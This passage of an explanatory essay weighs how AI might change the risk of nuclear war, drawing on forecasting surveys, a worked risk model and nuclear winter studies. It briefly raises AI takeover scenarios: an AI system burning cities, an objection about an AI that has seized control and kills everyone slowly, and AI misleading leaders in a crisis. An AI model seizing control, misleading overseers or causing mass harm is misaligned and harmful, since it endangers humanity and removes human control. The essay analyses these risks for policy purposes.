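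Older surveys covered different events. Eleven nuclear experts surveyed in 1997 gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. Participants in a 2022 tournament estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the medians were 3.4% for 12 experts and 1.8% for 88 superforecasters. The estimates fall over time largely because the events get much worse, from the use of a single weapon to hundreds of millions of deaths, so they don't show that experts became more optimistic.

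The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a Harvard seminar abstract, gives the same medians of 5% and 1%, but it seems to describe the 2024 survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. All these answers predate the end of New START and the 2026 war with Iran.

### Looking for AI's share

None of these surveys asked how much AI as a whole raises or lowers the chance of nuclear war. In the closest question, Williams and colleagues asked the same participants in summer 2024 about one policy, under which the five recognised nuclear powers would agree on which uses of AI in nuclear command are high-risk and suspend them. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%.

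The 20% could understate or overstate AI's contribution to nuclear risk. The policy doesn't cover the AI race, intelligence software outside the command system or the four other nuclear-armed states, so AI's harmful effects could be larger. But some participants counted the benefits of the cooperation that such an agreement would require, which might reduce risk even if AI posed no danger. The policy would also leave useful AI in place, so the answers can't show whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms.

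The way Williams and colleagues handled errors makes the result even harder to interpret. If a participant answered that the policy would increase risk, they treated the answer as a probable mistake and discarded or corrected it unless the participant's written explanation supported it. This is a sensible way to catch typing errors, but it could also remove the views of people who think AI makes nuclear forces safer. None of the answers in the final analysis showed an increase in risk.

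Participants disagreed about whether AI in nuclear command mattered. About a fifth of the experts expected the policy to have no effect, and some argued that no state planned to connect AI directly to nuclear command systems. One participant was more worried about false information reaching leaders in a crisis, which the policy would do little to prevent.

Other answers concern dangers that AI might affect. The median expert saw a 1.3% chance that, by 2030, a state would use a nuclear weapon because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The median superforecaster put this at 0.1%. AI in early-warning systems could make such a mistake more or less likely, but the two groups' estimates of that risk already differ by a factor of 13.

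The median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. This is surprising, because vulnerable submarines should make a first strike more tempting. Participants may have expected that enough other weapons would survive, or thought that even a small chance of retaliation would deter leaders.

The survey can be used to roughly estimate AI's indirect effects. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and would multiply their forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3 if it happened. That would raise a 5% forecast to 11.5%. If the overall risk is 5%, the risk without an invasion must be about 2.8%. If an AI race raised the chance of an invasion from 25% to 30%, the overall risk would rise from 5% to about 5.4%.

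The five-point increase in the chance of an invasion is invented, and the calculation combines medians from different sets of people. It also assumes that the invasion causes all the extra risk, although an invasion might partly be a sign that relations were already dangerous. Still, it shows that estimating AI's contribution requires a figure for how much AI changes the chance of a particular event.

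The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters judged how likely various confidence-building measures were to succeed, which helps a government choose between them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that compared forecasters' and specialists' estimates of the chance of nuclear use and of further escalation. Estimating the two separately is useful because AI could make one more likely and the other less likely.

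### A chain with invented numbers

The chance of a major nuclear war in any year is roughly the product of three factors:

annual risk = serious crises per year × chance of nuclear use in a crisis × chance that nuclear use spreads to a major war

Suppose a serious crisis happens every 20 years on average (0.05 a year), each crisis has a 5% chance of leading to nuclear use, and nuclear use has a 20% chance of spreading. The annual risk of nuclear use that spreads is then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. The table shows how AI might change this risk.

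| Effect of AI | Crises per year | Chance of use | Chance of spread | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 5% | 20% | 0.05% |
| Raises every factor by 30% | 0.065 | 6.5% | 26% | 0.11% |
| Raises crises and use by 30%, cuts spread by 40% | 0.065 | 6.5% | 12% | 0.051% |
| Cuts every factor by 30% | 0.035 | 3.5% | 14% | 0.017% |

In the second row, three moderate increases more than double the risk, because 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2. In the third row, AI causes more crises and makes each one more likely to turn nuclear, but the risk of a major war hardly changes. The annual chance of any nuclear use would still rise from 0.25% to 0.42%.

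Whether AI raises or lowers the total risk of nuclear war depends on its effect at every step. Rivalry over AI probably makes crises more likely, though nobody has shown by how much. Once a crisis begins, better sensors could prevent a false alarm, but software shared by several warning systems could make one more convincing. After the first nuclear explosion, AI could help leaders stay in contact and stop the fighting, or it could speed up attacks on the communications they need to do so.

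Uncertainty about each factor also compounds. If AI might multiply each one by 0.7 to 1.5, it might multiply the annual risk by 0.34 to 3.4, so it could remove as much as two-thirds of the risk or more than triple it. Strong evidence that AI causes more crises would narrow this range but might not settle whether AI raises or lowers the annual risk.

The factors can also affect one another. Suppose AI agents that break into foreign networks double the number of crises, but the extra crises are mostly minor, with a 1% chance of nuclear use instead of 5%. The extra crises would add 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0001 to the annual risk, raising it from 0.05% to 0.06%. Doubling the number of crises without changing the other factors would give 0.1%.

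### Counting the same war twice

Another way to estimate AI's effect is to study each danger separately and add up the results, but this can count the same war more than once, because one war can have several causes. For example, an AI race might worsen a dispute over Taiwan, a cyberattack might then disable a warning satellite, and a false alarm might lead to a launch. Separate studies of the race, the cyberattack and the false alarm would all count this war.

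Raising the annual risk from 0.05% to 0.11% would add about six major wars over 10,000 years. Suppose the AI race was a necessary cause of five of them, false alarms of four and cyberattacks of three. Adding these gives 12 wars, twice the actual number, because some wars had more than one necessary cause. Separate studies could correctly estimate how many wars removing each danger would prevent, but removing all three would prevent at most six.

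Studying the dangers separately can also miss wars that only a combination of them would cause. A false alarm might be harmless in calm times, and a hostile crisis might pass if no alarm occurred, but a false alarm during a crisis might start a war. A better method would be to take a single set of possible crises and compare how each would end with and without AI.

### How a nuclear war could cause famine

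A nuclear war could kill far more people through hunger than through explosions. Burning cities would produce soot, and some of it could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. There it could block sunlight for years, cooling the Earth and ruining harvests. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues made this idea famous in 1983 under the name "nuclear winter".

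The best-known recent estimates come from a 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, who combined climate, crop and fishery models to simulate the effects of wars of different sizes.

| War in the model | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
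| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that international trade in food stops. The outcome might be better if governments share food, grow crops that tolerate cold, or feed people grain that normally goes to animals. The model also leaves out damage the war could do to ports, fuel supplies and fertiliser factories, which might make the outcome worse.

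The main dispute is about the soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 nuclear weapons. Most of the simulated soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and they found little effect on the climate. Robock and his colleagues objected that the simulated fire was in an area with too little to burn. In 2020 a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the outcome depended strongly on the amount of fuel in the cities.

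Evidence from real fires is mixed on whether smoke would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 did not rise high enough to cause the global cooling that some scientists had feared. But after wildfires in British Columbia in 2017, sunlight warmed the smoke and lifted it well into the stratosphere, as nuclear winter models predict. Neither case involved a modern city burning after a nuclear explosion. The amount of smoke would also depend on the targets, because attacks on missile silos in open country would start much smaller fires than attacks on cities.

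The critics have given good reasons to doubt any exact death toll, especially for a smaller war. But they have not shown that a large war would be safe for the climate, and a government would be reckless to count on the critics being right.

### Extinction, collapse and mass death

Chin defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, and treats existential risks as a subset. A nuclear war could be catastrophic in this sense without causing extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

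Even the worst famine in the table would not cause human extinction. The model begins with 6.7 billion people, so about a billion would still have food after the war between the United States and Russia, roughly the world's population in 1800. Australia and New Zealand would be among the best places to survive because they are far from the likely targets and produce much more food than they eat. Robock himself has said that Sagan exaggerated when he spoke of human extinction.

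A 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Michael Vermeer and colleagues looked for a scenario in which AI would clearly threaten everyone's survival, considering nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale changes to the climate). According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction and pandemics were a bigger threat.

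Their argument about nuclear war is mainly physical. People live too far apart for the explosions to kill everyone, and the world has too few warheads to contaminate all its farmland. Even if an AI system set fire to the cities with the most fuel, the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs. This argument also applies to a war that human leaders start because AI misled them, and those leaders would not be trying to kill the last survivors.

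The RAND team called one scenario a true extinction threat: the mass production of gases that would overheat the planet. It was unclear how AI would help cause this. The Sociable also quotes the study's warning that an attacker might "employ multiple methods together". A nuclear war could similarly be more dangerous if the countries involved also used biological weapons, or if a pandemic struck while people were starving.

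Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI system that had taken control of the world could take as long as it needed to kill everyone, even with simple technology. This is a strong objection to using the RAND study to dismiss the danger of an AI takeover, but it has little bearing on a nuclear war between states, after which no such system would be killing the survivors.

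The RAND study is less helpful on unrecoverable collapse, because it tested for extinction. Survivors would keep books, tools and much of their knowledge, and they could reuse metal from ruined cities. But they would have less oil and coal within easy reach than people had in 1800, and might fight over what remained. No society has had to recover from such a disaster, so historical comparisons are weak. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of its population, but the plague left buildings and farmland intact.

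Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* covers a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked separately about nuclear extinction and nuclear catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.074% among superforecasters and 0.55% among experts. For catastrophe, the medians were 4% and 8%. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians suggests that about 2% (superforecasters) or 7% (experts) of such catastrophes would end in extinction. These ratios are rough and leave out unrecoverable collapse.

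In this invented example, AI raises the annual risk of a major nuclear war from 0.05% to 0.11%. Over a century, that raises the chance of such a war from about 4.9% to about 10.4%, an increase of 5.5 percentage points. If 2% of major wars became existential catastrophes, AI would add about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk over the century, and if 7% did, about 0.4. AI could also change the share of wars that become existential catastrophes, lowering it by helping survivors grow food in a colder climate or raising it by leaving societies dependent on data centres and networks that the war had destroyed.

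### Does it help to call the risk existential?

A sceptic could say that it doesn't matter whether nuclear war is an existential risk, because a war that killed 10 million people would be one of the worst events in history, and governments should try to prevent it whether or not humanity would eventually recover. Vermeer doubts that nuclear war would cause extinction but still describes it, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, as a real and tangible concern. Calling nuclear war existential may even do harm, by drawing attention to an unresolved argument about soot and away from the people a war would certainly kill.

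The sceptic is right that most measures to reduce nuclear risk can be justified without appealing to a small chance of extinction. Checking warning systems for shared errors, for example, is worthwhile if a nuclear war would kill ten million people. Concern for people alive today is also enough reason to prioritise preventing the largest wars, since those could kill billions.

The label matters when preventing deaths and protecting humanity's future require different policies. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes, and there is a 5% chance of a major nuclear war this century. Such a war would kill two billion people and have a 10% chance of causing an unrecoverable collapse.

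| Programme | Expected lives saved in the war | Reduction in existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Better crisis communications, which cut the chance of war from 5% to 4.9% | 2 million | 0.01 points |
| Protected seeds, tools and knowledge, which cut the chance of collapse after a war from 10% to 5% | Few | 0.25 points |

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should choose crisis communications, while someone who gives great weight to future generations may prefer the protected supplies, even though they would save few people during the war. Although the figures are invented, people do disagree about how much weight to give future generations, and more accurate forecasts of nuclear war would not resolve that disagreement.

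The label also affects how nuclear war compares with other dangers. If a pandemic is more likely than a nuclear war to cause extinction, a foundation that cares only about extinction might spend its money on preventing pandemics, even if nuclear war is expected to kill more people. That is a reason to state expected deaths alongside existential risk.

People have a similar disagreement about how much risk to accept in a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis in which the hawks favoured whatever seemed most likely to remove the Soviet missiles, even at a small risk of disaster. The doves wanted to minimise the risk of nuclear catastrophe, even if that made removing the missiles less likely. Both groups would have agreed that a nuclear war would be terrible. A leader who believes it could also end civilisation permanently has a further reason to side with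 the doves, even when an AI system reports that the risk of escalation is small.
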